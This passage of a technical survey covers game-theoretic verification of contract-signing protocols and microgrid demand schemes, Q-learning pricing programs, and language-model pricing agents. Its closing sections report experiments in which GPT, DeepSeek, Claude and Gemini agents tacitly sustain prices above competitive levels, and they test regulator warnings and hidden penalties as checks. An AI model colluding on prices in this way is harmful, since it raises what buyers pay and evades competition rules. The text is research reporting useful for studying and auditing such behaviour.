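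Mocha found no failure with one dishonest signer out of four, so checking each signer's opportunities separately would have missed the problem. With two dishonest signers, it found a stranger failure, in which signers 2 and 3 can arrange for honest signer 1 to get nothing while honest signer 4 gets every signature. The two cheats do not get a complete set themselves. Foxabbott and colleagues' definition of collusion requires the colluders to benefit, so this would count only if someone rewarded them in another way.

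T receives the same requests in this case as in one of the attacks by three dishonest signers, where signer 4 is part of the plot. Here, signer 4 follows the rules and asks T for help because it has to. No one can tell from T's record of requests alone whether signer 4 conspired or merely benefited.

### Proof that another signer has started

With three signers, checks in Mocha showed no fairness failure in the Garay–MacKenzie protocol, but abuse-freeness failed. In the failing run, signer 3 is honest and starts by sending promises to the other two. Signer 2 sends a promise to signer 1 and asks T to abort. Signer 1 then asks T for a signed contract. T refuses, and its reply lists signers 1 and 2 as having received an abort.

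That list is the mistake. The rules never allow signer 1 to request an abort, so signer 1 can appear on the list only if it asked for a signed contract. Such a request must include promises from every signer, and T verifies them. Signer 1 can therefore show T's reply to an outsider as proof that signer 3 has started to sign, while signers 1 and 2 can still either quit or complete the contract.

The requirement that this never happen is

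⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□¬(proof ∧ ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩□¬obtained ∧ ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩□(stopped → signed)).

Here "proof" means that signer 1 has T's revealing reply. "Obtained" and "stopped" refer to signer 3, and "signed" means that both dishonest signers have signer 3's signature. The strategy can differ between occurrences of ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩, which is right here because the advantage is having both options.

Mocha first evaluated this formula as true. An honest signer 3 may contact T whenever the rules allow, which could stop the other two from completing the contract. To model an optimistic signer, Chadha and colleagues added an agent that controls how long signer 3 waits, and included it in the coalition with signers 1 and 2. This agent represents signer 3's patience, so it could not have made an agreement with them. With the agent in the coalition, the formula was false when signer 3 could wait for up to three steps.

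Chadha and colleagues proposed leaving the list out of T's reply. Garay and MacKenzie suggested letting signer 1 request an abort instead, so that an abort reply would no longer prove that signer 3 had started.

### Why small checks were not enough

To restore fairness with four signers, Chadha and colleagues rewrote T's rules so that T overturns an abort only if it can infer that every signer who received one has been dishonest. T records the highest level of promise that each of these signers could honestly have sent before contacting T. If another signer later presents a higher-level promise from the same signer, T knows that the signer continued when it should have stopped.

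Mocha found no errors in the revised protocol with three or four signers, although Chadha and colleagues warned that this did not prove the protocol correct. Aybek Mukhamedov and Mark Ryan then showed that fairness fails with five signers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report in *Game-Based Verification of Multi-Party Contract Signing Protocols* that it also fails with any larger number.

In the attack that Mukhamedov and Ryan called abort chaining, dishonest signers send T a series of requests in an order that forces T to give an abort to an honest signer who has already sent out a signature. Mukhamedov and Ryan also argued informally that no change to T's rules for handling requests for a contract could solve the problem.

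The original protocol passed the fairness check with three signers and failed with four, and the repaired one passed with four and failed with five. Although a failure in a small model is a real flaw in that version of the protocol, a pass doesn't show that versions with more signers are fair. The risk of missing a flaw in a larger version is especially high here because adding a signer changes the instructions for all the others.

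Mukhamedov and Ryan designed a new protocol and proved that it is fair for any number of signers. Zhang and colleagues checked it in Mocha and found no flaw with two, three or four signers. With five, a full fairness check was infeasible, so they built a separate model for each possible abort-chaining scenario. They considered only cases with one honest signer, since four dishonest signers can do anything that a smaller group can. These models cover every abort-chaining attack but might miss other kinds of attack.

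Small checks can still find errors that designers miss. Zhang and colleagues also found a fairness attack on another published protocol, which had just three signers and which its designers had verified only at a conceptual level.

### Sharing electricity between households

In a microgrid, neighbours meet their demand for electricity from local sources such as wind and solar power. Demand has to stay fairly even because peaks are expensive. In 2011, Hanno Hildmann and Fabrice Saffre proposed an algorithm to keep it even, and PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management* describes the algorithm's rules and gives code for a model of them.

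At each time step, a distribution manager contacts a random household, which may have a new load (a task that uses electricity). If the current cost is within an agreed limit, the household starts the load. Otherwise, it starts the load with an agreed probability, P_start. In the model, each load lasts one to four steps, and the limit is low enough that a household is certain to start its load only when no other load is running.

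When n loads are running, each costs n per step, so the total cost is n². Hildmann and Saffre measure the value to households as the number of loads running divided by their cost. A household with one of n running loads therefore gets a value of 1/n in that step:

| Loads running | Value to each household with a load | Total value | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
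| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 9 |

Hildmann and Saffre's simulations showed that the algorithm reduces peak demand and total cost while giving households good value, provided that everyone follows it. To find out what happens if some households don't, an analyst needs a logic that handles probabilities and quantities as well as coalitions.

### Adding probabilities and rewards

In 2012, Chen, Forejt and colleagues introduced such a logic, rPATL, in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*. It extends ATL to games in which one player at a time chooses an action and the result may be random. Two of its main kinds of formula are:

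- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥0.95[◇done]: coalition C has a strategy that makes "done" true eventually with probability at least 0.95, whatever the other players do.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩R≥20[◇done]: coalition C has a strategy that makes its expected total reward, added up until "done" is true, at least 20, whatever the other players do.

An analyst can also replace the threshold with "max=?" to ask for the highest value the coalition can guarantee. A model checker then treats the coalition as one player and everyone else as a single opponent. Chen and colleagues implemented this method in PRISM-games, an extension of the PRISM model checker. PRISM-games calculates the values by repeated approximation and stops when they barely change from one step to the next.

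Rewards let the checker determine whether punishment in the two-price market is strong enough to deter undercutting. The reward-and-punishment formula could only show whether punishment occurs. The basic logic adds up rewards without discounting, but Chen and colleagues mention in the extended version of their paper that an analyst can represent discounting by modifying the game. One way is to end the game with probability 1 − δ after each period. Suppose seller 2's program is grim trigger and the market starts at HH. When δ is 0.9, seller 1 can then expect to earn at most 30, which it gets by keeping its price high. When δ is 0.4, the most it can expect is about 5.67, which it gets by undercutting immediately, while keeping its price high would earn only 5.

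### Who gains by ignoring the limit

Chen and colleagues modelled two to seven households over three days of 16 steps each. They began by finding the best P_start for households that all follow the algorithm. Šimaitis (2013), in a doctoral thesis also titled *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, gives the values and the sizes of the models:

| Households | Best P_start | States |
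|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 5,302 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 33,528 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 178,272 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 743,904 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 2,384,369 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 6,241,312 |

With two households, the best P_start is 1, so the limit has no effect. With six or seven, a household should hold back 40 per cent of the time when the cost is above the limit.

Chen and colleagues then let a coalition ignore the limit and calculated the highest expected value per household it could guarantee. They repeated this for coalitions of every size, from one household to all of them. Individuals and small coalitions could guarantee more per household than any larger coalition, so households had a strong incentive to break the rules alone or in small groups.

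A single step helps to explain this. Suppose one neighbour's load is already running. A household that waits gets nothing in that step, while one that starts its load gets 1/2 and reduces the neighbour's value from 1 to 1/2. If two households start loads together, each gets only 1/3. If the neighbour is in the same coalition, starting another load gains the coalition nothing, because the total value is 1 however many loads are running. The coalition's gain comes from outsiders, and a larger coalition has fewer of them.

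The size of the effect may depend partly on how the researchers calculated a coalition's value. Chen and colleagues define it as the sum of the members' values. Šimaitis's definition and PRISM's published code give the coalition a single 1/n whenever at least one member has a load running. If two members run the only two loads, the first method gives the coalition 1, or 1/2 per household, and the second gives it 1/2, or 1/4 per household. The second method therefore makes larger coalitions look worse, which could exaggerate the advantage of small ones.

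Hildmann and Saffre's simulations did not reveal this weakness because every simulated household obeyed the algorithm. The coalition check needed only the published rules and a demand curve, so designers could run a similar check before connecting any homes.

### A penalty that changes the incentive

To remedy this, Chen and colleagues let the manager cancel one load per step if the cost exceeds the limit. In the code, the manager can do this whenever at least two loads are running. With this change, full cooperation gave the best value per household, and small coalitions could no longer guarantee more by deviating. According to PRISM, a household that deviates alone now also risks a considerably lower payoff.

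The manager isn't part of the coalition, so the calculation assumes that the manager uses its power in the way that hurts the coalition most. A manager that seldom cancelled anything might not deter anyone. As with the retaliating sellers, the threat of punishment sustains cooperation, but here the cooperation keeps electricity costs down.

Šimaitis could not analyse more than seven households because the number of states grows exponentially. He found clear patterns across the sizes he could check, but the contract-signing protocols give reason not to assume that such patterns continue. A real microgrid might have far more households, and one cancellation per step might then be too weak a penalty.

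### When the others have goals of their own

Treating everyone outside the coalition as an opponent is a cautious way to calculate what the coalition can guarantee, because neighbours usually want to run their own appliances, not spoil someone else's plans. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) extended rPATL and PRISM-games to Nash equilibria between two players or two coalitions with separate goals, and allowed players to move simultaneously.

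In one example, a single player and a coalition of two others decide whether to cooperate. If nobody cooperates, the player earns 2 and the coalition earns 4. If everyone cooperates, the player earns 6 and the coalition earns 9. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the method selects the one with the higher total.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues call this the social welfare equilibrium, but the total includes only the two sides whose goals the analyst has specified. If both sides were sellers, the equilibrium with the highest total could be the one with the highest prices, and the buyers' losses would not count.

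## Q-learning sellers whose strategies can be read

People wrote the rules of the contract-signing protocols and the household energy scheme, but a pricing program that learns by trial and error develops its own strategy, which the seller using it may not know. For the simplest learning programs, the finished strategy is a table that an analyst can copy directly into a game structure.

### How Q-learning works

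Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, uses a table with a row for each state and a column for each price. Each cell holds an estimate of the discounted profit from charging that price in that state and pricing as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the program charges price p in state s, earns π and arrives in state s′. It then updates one cell:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, p) + α · (π + δ · highest value in row s′)

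The learning rate α determines how much weight new experience gets, and δ is the discount factor. The program usually charges the price with the highest value in its current row. Sometimes it picks a price at random instead, because it cannot learn about prices it never tries. These random choices become rarer over time. Once they have nearly stopped and the table has settled, the strategy is to charge the highest-valued price in each row.

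A single Q-learner in an unchanging environment learns the best strategy if it explores enough. This is not guaranteed for two competing Q-learners, because each one's environment includes the other, whose strategy keeps changing.

### The experiment by Calvano and colleagues

Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learners in a simulated market for similar products that cost 1 to make. The one-period Nash price was about 1.47 and the joint monopoly price about 1.93. Each learner chose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and the discount factor δ was 0.95. The state was the last pair of prices, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 states, and each learner's Q-table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

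They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. A session ended when neither strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which took from about 400,000 to several million periods. Average Δ ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 across the combinations. It was 0.85 for the combination they studied most closely, and still 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

To find out why neither program cut its price, the researchers forced one to undercut the other for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies again. On average, the rival lowered its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back gradually. For example, when both programs had settled at 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the undercut. Most of these price wars ended within five to seven periods. The undercut was unprofitable in more than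 95 per cent of cases.

The programs' patience also affected Δ, which fell to 0.16 with δ = 0.35. One would expect this if the prospect of later losses had been keeping prices high. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude in the sense that requires reward and punishment.

### Turning the table into a model

This system suits AMC unusually well. As in the two-price market, the analyst can build seller 2's learned strategy into the model and leave seller 1 free to choose any move. Seller 2 then has one move in each of the 225 states and seller 1 has 15, so the model has 3,375 transitions.

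In 64 per cent of sessions in the closely studied experiment, each program ended up charging a constant price. For such a pair, let "settled" be true when both sellers have just charged their long-run prices. Let "undercut" be true when seller 1 has charged less than its long-run price while seller 2 kept to its own, and "2 lower" when seller 2's latest price is below its long-run price. "Every undercut is answered" is then

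νX.((undercut → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○"2 lower") ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩○X).

The analyst evaluates this in the settled state and hardly needs a model checker, because seller 2 remembers only one period. If seller 1's long-run price is the tenth on the list, it can undercut with any of nine lower prices, so the analyst only has to read the nine entries in seller 2's strategy that give its responses to them.

Calvano and colleagues also tried every possible one-period price cut, but they reported the rival's response mostly as averages over sessions. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) object in *Artificial Collusion* that an average could hide many sessions in which the rival did not respond. Checking the formula gives a separate answer for each pair.

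"After one forced undercut, prices return" requires seller 1 to be free for one period and follow its own program from then on. The version of AMC with named strategies can express this. If s₁ and s₂ are the two learned strategies, the formula is

[∅, (2: s₂)](undercut → μY.(settled ∨ [∅, (1: s₁, 2: s₂)]Y)).

The first operator lets seller 1 charge any price, and the second makes both sellers follow their tables. Each round of the fixed-point calculation adds the states that are one step further from the settled state, so the number of rounds gives the length of the longest price war.

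If the final set contains all 225 states, prices also recover after both sellers deviate together, or after a second cut during a price war. Calvano and colleagues checked this by tracing the graph of each pair's strategies, without using formal logic. In 92 per cent of sessions, every state led back to the long-run prices.

A third formula covers plans that a single forced cut cannot test. Let "more" be true when seller 1 has just earned more than it does at the long-run prices. With only seller 2's program built in,

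⟨⟨1⟩⟩○νX.(more ∧ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩○X)

means that seller 1 can earn more in every future period. If this is true in the settled state, the punishment fails to deter seller 1 however patient it is. In the deviation test, seller 1 returns to its learned strategy after one period, so the test examines only one plan for each cut. There are 759,375 possible plans for just the next five periods, and the formula covers plans of any length.

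If the formula is false, undercutting may still be profitable, because a large early gain can outweigh a later loss. PRISM-games could determine whether it is by calculating the highest discounted profit seller 1 can get against seller 2's table.

Nobody appears to have published a check of learned pricing tables against specifications in AMC or any other temporal logic. Such a check is feasible, and researchers have done several equivalent calculations by other methods. *Learning to Charge More* gives sufficient conditions on the learned tables for the strategies to be grim triggers, and an analyst with the tables could test those conditions directly. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) mentions a possible rule under which regulators would write formal specifications and sellers would have to prove that their algorithms satisfy them.

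The model grows quickly as sellers are added. With one program built in and the others free, it has 759,375 transitions for three sellers and about 171 million for four. The model also covers only a strategy that has stopped changing. If seller 2 kept learning, each state would have to include seller 2's whole table of estimates, and the model would no longer be small.

### A pair that passes the deviation test

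Den Boer and colleagues question whether a price war followed by a recovery shows that punishment sustains high prices. They simplified the market to two prices, the Nash price (L) and the monopoly price (H), so they could examine all 256 pairs of strategies. In one of their examples, both sellers charge L after LH and H otherwise.

Suppose an experimenter forces seller 1 to undercut from HH. The market moves to LH, both sellers charge L, and then both return to H. With den Boer and colleagues' profits, the cut is unprofitable if δ is above about 0.27, so the pair passes the deviation test. But if seller 2 undercuts, the market moves to HL and seller 1 continues to charge H. Seller 2 could charge L forever without seller 1 responding, so the two strategies are not in equilibrium.

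The reward-and-punishment formula is true for seller 2's program and false for seller 1's. The formula about earning more forever is true when the sellers' roles are swapped. An inspector would therefore catch this pair by checking both programs or by forcing each seller in turn to undercut.

Den Boer and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of learning with two prices:

| Where the two strategies ended up | Share of runs |
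|---|---|
| Both punish an undercut for one period, then return to H | 41% |
| Both use grim trigger | 2.4% |
| Both always charge L | 3.6% |
| Not in equilibrium | about 53% |

Only the first two rows are collusive equilibria, but both sellers charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time. Many of those high prices therefore came from strategies that at least one seller could have improved on.

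In the original experiment, Calvano and colleagues ran the deviation test and also compared each seller's strategy with the best reply to its rival's. They reported that both sellers were playing best replies at the long-run prices in about half of the sessions. On average, a seller earned only 0.2 per cent less than it would have with a best reply.

### Does the price war deter undercutting?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, came closest to a full model check. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same 15-price market, stopped the learning and examined all 225 states for each pair. Their results confirm the original pattern. After a forced one-period undercut, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs and prices returned in 1,006. The undercut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

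They then calculated the most profitable way to price against each program's table. Switching to it would have raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and both sellers were already playing a best reply in only one pair. After undercutting, a seller can plan its next prices around the rival's response instead of returning to its old strategy. Such plans were often profitable even where a single price cut was not.

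This can be reconciled with the loss of only 0.2 per cent in the original experiment if, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso understand it, the earlier calculation allowed a seller to change one price and then return to its learned strategy. The gain also depended on training. Most of their pairs trained for a fixed 2 million steps with regular restarts. In five pairs trained until their strategies stabilised, as in the original experiment, an average gain of 10.4 per cent remained, though five pairs are too few for a precise estimate.

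When the experimenters forced a seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. In 914 pairs, all 225 states led to the same long-run prices or price cycle, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that this return is not evidence of a rule for punishing and forgiving.

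Calvano and colleagues had considered a similar explanation, that the system was merely drifting back to rest. They argued that this was unlikely because, after a small undercut, both sellers' prices fell below the forced price before recovering. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that punishing price rises is also compatible with equilibrium, since a strategy may punish any departure from the expected prices. The reward-and-punishment formula doesn't cover price rises, so it can be true whether or not seller 2 punishes them. To exclude programs that do, an analyst would have to add the condition that seller 2 does not lower its price after seller 1 raises its own.

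### Incomplete learning

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the programs' failure to learn profitable undercutting to the way exploration fades. As random choices become rarer, the programs spend nearly all their time around the long-run prices and stop updating most other cells, so they never discover the profitable plans. When the experimenters matched the trained programs with a grim-trigger opponent that started at a cooperative price, 77 per cent undercut it within four periods and lost its cooperation for good.

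John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes also attribute high prices to what the programs fail to evaluate. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the cell for the price it charged. In their simulations, programs that also updated the cells for the other prices, using what each price would have earned, moved to competitive prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the programs in that study explored mechanically instead of at random, and they maintain that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

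Den Boer and colleagues add that the learning takes too long to benefit a firm. With δ = 0.95, profit earned after the first 165 periods makes up less than 0.1 per cent of a seller's total discounted profit, but the strategies take hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms could train their programs in simulation before using them. They tested part of this idea by giving trained programs new partners. Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then rose again as the programs kept learning. The programs settled in less than a tenth of the original time.

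Reading the tables can settle the argument about best replies, which concerns what the programs have learned, but not the argument about timing, which concerns whether firms would want such programs.

### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices can arise without punishment or a failure to optimise. The arguments so far assume that they require one or the other.

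In a simplified example, two sellers charge whole-number prices from 1 to 10, have no costs and compete for one buyer per period. The buyer takes the cheaper offer, or picks at random if the prices are equal. If the sellers met only once, competition would push the price down to 1 or 2. Seller 2, however, ignores seller 1 and tosses a coin each period, charging 10 for heads and 5 for tails.

Seller 1 uses a no-regret algorithm, which learns to earn about as much as the best single price would have earned against its rival's actual prices. If seller 1 charges 4, it always makes the sale and earns 4. If it charges 9, it makes the sale half the time and earns 4.5 on average, which is the most it can get. Seller 1 therefore learns to charge 9. Seller 2 makes the sale the other half of the time, when it charges 5, so it earns 2.5 on average, and buyers pay 7 on average.

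Seller 2 sometimes prices high, which makes it worthwhile for seller 1 to price high, and at other times prices lower to undercut seller 1. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices end up at a substantial fraction of the monopoly price whenever one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. In their numerical results, this fraction is at least about 74 per cent.

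They also prove that, for a somewhat stronger type of learning algorithm, some fixed distribution of prices gives an equilibrium in the choice of algorithms, so neither seller would gain by switching to another. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* reports that Natalie Collina and Eshwar Arunachaleswaran first expected the learning seller to abandon its algorithm, but then realised that it had no reason to.

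The reward-and-punishment formula is false for seller 2 in the example, because seller 2 may charge 10 right after an undercut. Seller 1 responds to its rival only gradually, as its averages change. A model that includes seller 1's program would need states that record how each price has performed so far, not just the last pair of prices.

Writing a different AMC formula would not fully solve the problem, because AMC has no probabilities. An analyst can represent seller 2's coin only by letting seller 2 charge either 5 or 10 in each period. The same model would also describe a seller that charges 10 one time in ten. Against that seller, seller 1 would do best by charging 4, and buyers would pay 4 instead of 7. A logic such as rPATL could represent the difference between the two sellers' strategies.

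Hartline accepts that these prices are not competitive but denies that the sellers are colluding. He argues that the learning seller is only finding the best reply to the demand it faces, as any good pricing algorithm would, so only the other seller is behaving non-competitively. On this view, the reward-and-punishment formula correctly classifies the sellers as not colluding when it is false. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion instead. Buyers pay the same under either definition, but the economist Mallesh Pai told Quanta Magazine that without a threat or an agreement, a regulator would find it very hard to object to the prices.

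### Other algorithms and settings

*By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found that two other learning methods, PPO and DQN, can reach supracompetitive prices without instructions to do so. Both use neural networks, which contain no table of strategies, but if a network's only input is the last pair of prices, an analyst can run it on all 225 pairs and write down its choices. Two periods of memory give 50,625 possible inputs, which is still manageable.

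The results depend on how the programs learn. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, describes work in which Q-learners that kept exploring enough did not collude. It also finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* (2026) points out that the experiments require competitors to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, and suggests that firms would need an explicit agreement to do this.

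The number of available prices also matters. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased it from 15 to 100 without increasing the training, the average price fell from 64 per cent of the way between the Nash and monopoly prices to 24 per cent. Calvano and colleagues had found Δ = 0.70 with 100 prices. Part of the difference arises because Δ measures profit, which at first rises faster than price as sellers move from the Nash price towards the monopoly price. Training may explain another part, because Calvano and colleagues ran their programs until the strategies settled.

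*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) looks for signs of collusion in the shape of the whole graph. In the equilibria it analyses, collusive strategies tend to have longer paths than competitive strategies back to the long-run prices, and fewer states that lead there directly. The paper then applies these measures to learned strategies, including those of Q-learners like Calvano and colleagues'. An analyst could turn the first sign into a specification, because an AMC formula can require prices to return to their long-run levels within a given number of steps.

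Checking one program on its own does not show what prices it will reach with a new partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, with learning still switched off, the average price fell from 67 per cent to 13 per cent of the way to the monopoly price. Seller 2's table stays the same when its partner changes, so "every undercut is answered" remains true at the old long-run prices, but the market may never reach those prices with the new partner. To predict what buyers will pay, an inspector has to include both programs in the model and start it from the sellers' current prices.

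## Language-model sellers that can be re-run

A language model has no strategy table to read, but its behavior is unusually easy to test. Each time a language-model agent sets a price, a program sends the model a prompt containing its instructions, a record of past prices and any notes it wrote earlier. The model retains no other information between calls. An experimenter who keeps the prompt can therefore put the agent back in the same situation, change one line and run it again, as many times as they like.

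### GPT-4 in a two-seller market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learners. There, the cost is 1, the Nash price about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, but not the demand function. Each also wrote plans and insights for itself to use in the next period. The agents could communicate with each other only through their prices.

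All the prompts made long-run profit the agent's top priority. Fish and colleagues varied only the lines that followed:

- The profit prompt told the agent to explore different strategies, but not to do anything that would undermine profitability.
- The volume prompt encouraged risky or aggressive experiments, and pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually sells more.

Over 21 runs of 300 periods per prompt, both prompts led to prices above the Nash level. Prices averaged 1.69 with the volume prompt. The profit prompt produced higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits close to the monopoly level. Agents with either prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether a lower price usually sells more, so ignorance of this effect doesn't explain the difference.

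Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a reasoning model released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, and each seller's profit averaged 27.19. Profit is 22.29 at the Nash price and 33.75 at the monopoly price, so Δ was about 0.43.

Another version of the volume prompt added that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. Impatience should weaken collusion, but the average price barely changed, at 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their plans.

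### Looking for reward and punishment

Fish and colleagues tested whether fear of a price war kept prices high by resetting each run to an early period, replacing the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erasing its insights. Over 3,024 such resets, the agent's next price was on average 0.039 higher than in the original run. When the sentence was about undercutting instead, the next price was 0.038 lower. Erasing the insights cannot explain both effects, since they were in opposite directions.

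These resets changed what the agent had written but left its rival's past prices unchanged, so Fish and colleagues studied reactions to the rival using prices from the original runs. They estimated how an agent's price depended on both sellers' prices one period earlier. With the profit prompt, when the rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's price was about 0.010 lower in the next period, and roughly half of that reduction carried over to each period after that. With the volume prompt, the reduction was only about 0.002.

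Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, but ordinary competition would also produce it. In this market, the best reply to a rival's price of 1.80 is about 1.61, and to 1.47 it is 1.47. A seller that always played the best reply to its rival's last price would therefore react about four times as strongly as the profit-prompt agents did.

The estimated reaction also looks too weak to deter undercutting. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80, and one cuts its price to 1.61 for a single period. It gains about 3.7 in profit, compared with a Nash profit of about 22.3 per seller. If the rival reacts as estimated, the undercutter later loses only about 2.0 in total, even if it values future profit as highly as current profit. But agents may react more sharply to a sudden large cut than to the small price changes that make up most of the record.

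Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found that the prompts had the same effect on prices. With the profit prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the Nash price, compared with 29 per cent with the volume prompt. However, the difference in how strongly agents reacted to their rivals was reversed. When a rival's price was 0.10 lower, the associated reduction in an agent's own price was about 0.008 with the profit prompt and 0.017 with the volume prompt. The agents that reacted more strongly had lower prices, so the strength of such reactions is a poor measure of collusion.

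### Patience, information and the number of sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used the same market to study what happens when sellers differ. Their agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and the prompt gave each agent a discount factor. They ran each combination of sellers 10 times, for up to 1,000 periods each, and stopped a run early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods.

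Two patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, averaged a price of 1.80. Two agents with a discount factor of 0 averaged 1.47, the Nash price. A patient agent paired with an impatient one averaged 1.62. These agents responded to impatience, unlike those of Fish and colleagues, but the instruction was much stronger. A discount factor of 0 makes future profit worthless, whereas the earlier prompt only ranked it below immediate profit.

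When one of two patient agents could not see its rival's past prices, and so could not punish an undercut, the average price fell to 1.58. Pairing an agent with a trained Q-learner also kept prices low, and those pairs never met the stopping rule. Pairing a 32-billion-parameter agent with a 14-billion-parameter agent had much less effect on price. The average was 1.78, although the pair took 458 periods to reach the stopping rule instead of 195.

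Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens with four or five sellers. They compare every market with the two-seller Nash price of 1.47, but the Nash price falls as sellers are added. Recalculating it for each market from their demand function gives a different picture:

| Sellers | Price | Nash price for this number of sellers | Reported increase over 1.47 | Increase over the correct Nash price |
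|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

Four sellers raised prices above the competitive level by as large a percentage as two did. Three sellers reached 2.00, which is exactly the joint monopoly price for three, but the agents may have settled on it because it is a round number. The five-seller figure is the lowest price in the final period, so it underestimates the average.

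### Telling agents not to collude

Keppo and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini with and without a simple instruction to avoid collusion, using five runs per condition. The instruction lowered the average price set by two patient agents from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. If both sellers charged 1.04, each would earn about a tenth of its Nash profit, so few firms would choose such an instruction voluntarily.

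The result without the instruction is also odd, because 2.31 is well above the monopoly price. If both sellers charged it, Δ would be only about 0.14, although buyers would pay more than under a monopoly. When a patient GPT-5-mini agent faced an impatient one, the average price fell to 2.00. Keppo and colleagues count this as weaker collusion, but Δ at that price would be about 0.96, so the difference in patience brought the sellers closer to the monopoly outcome.

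Other tests of instructions gave less striking results. Garra told DeepSeek-V3.1 agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices. Garra's index measures price instead of profit, with 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. With the profit prompt, the index fell from 0.57 to 0.24 when agents received this warning, but six of seven runs stayed above the Nash price.

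A financial penalty worked better. Garra reduced the agents' profits when prices stayed high, without telling them about the penalty. The index fell to 0.08, and three of seven runs ended above the Nash price. Garra also added a third seller that charged random prices around the old Nash price. This pushed the two agents' prices below the Nash price for the new market.

*Institutional AI* (2026) studied language-model sellers that choose quantities instead of prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion in that study, but external enforcement did. These experiments used different models, markets and wording, so an inspector cannot assume that an instruction that worked in one will work in another.

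### Markets with different models

Lee put four sellers in each market and varied which models they used. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek flash model, all cheap models with their reasoning turned down or off. Lee ran 11 combinations 20 times each for 200 periods. Each agent saw the last 20 periods and its own short notes. The Nash price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. These were some of the results for the last 50 periods:

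| Sellers | Average Δ | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
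| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The four GPT sellers had a negative Δ because they mostly charged far too much, not because they competed. Lee's results therefore show why an inspector needs to see prices as well as profits.

Lee argues that prices were high in markets with Gemini because sellers bargain through their prices and Gemini starts higher. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stayed at the level they had reached, so markets that started higher tended to finish higher. The evidence for this account is the overall pattern. None of the seven effects of mixing models remained significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, although the low Δ in markets with one seller of each model remained significant in a second test.

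The sellers that kept prices high profited less than their rivals. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini's average price was 1.85 and DeepSeek's was 1.79, but Gemini's own Δ was 0.59 and DeepSeek's was 0.87. Similarly, when Fish and colleagues paired the two prompts, the profit-prompt agent charged more but the volume-prompt agent earned more.

### Undercuts that happened and undercuts that an experimenter forces

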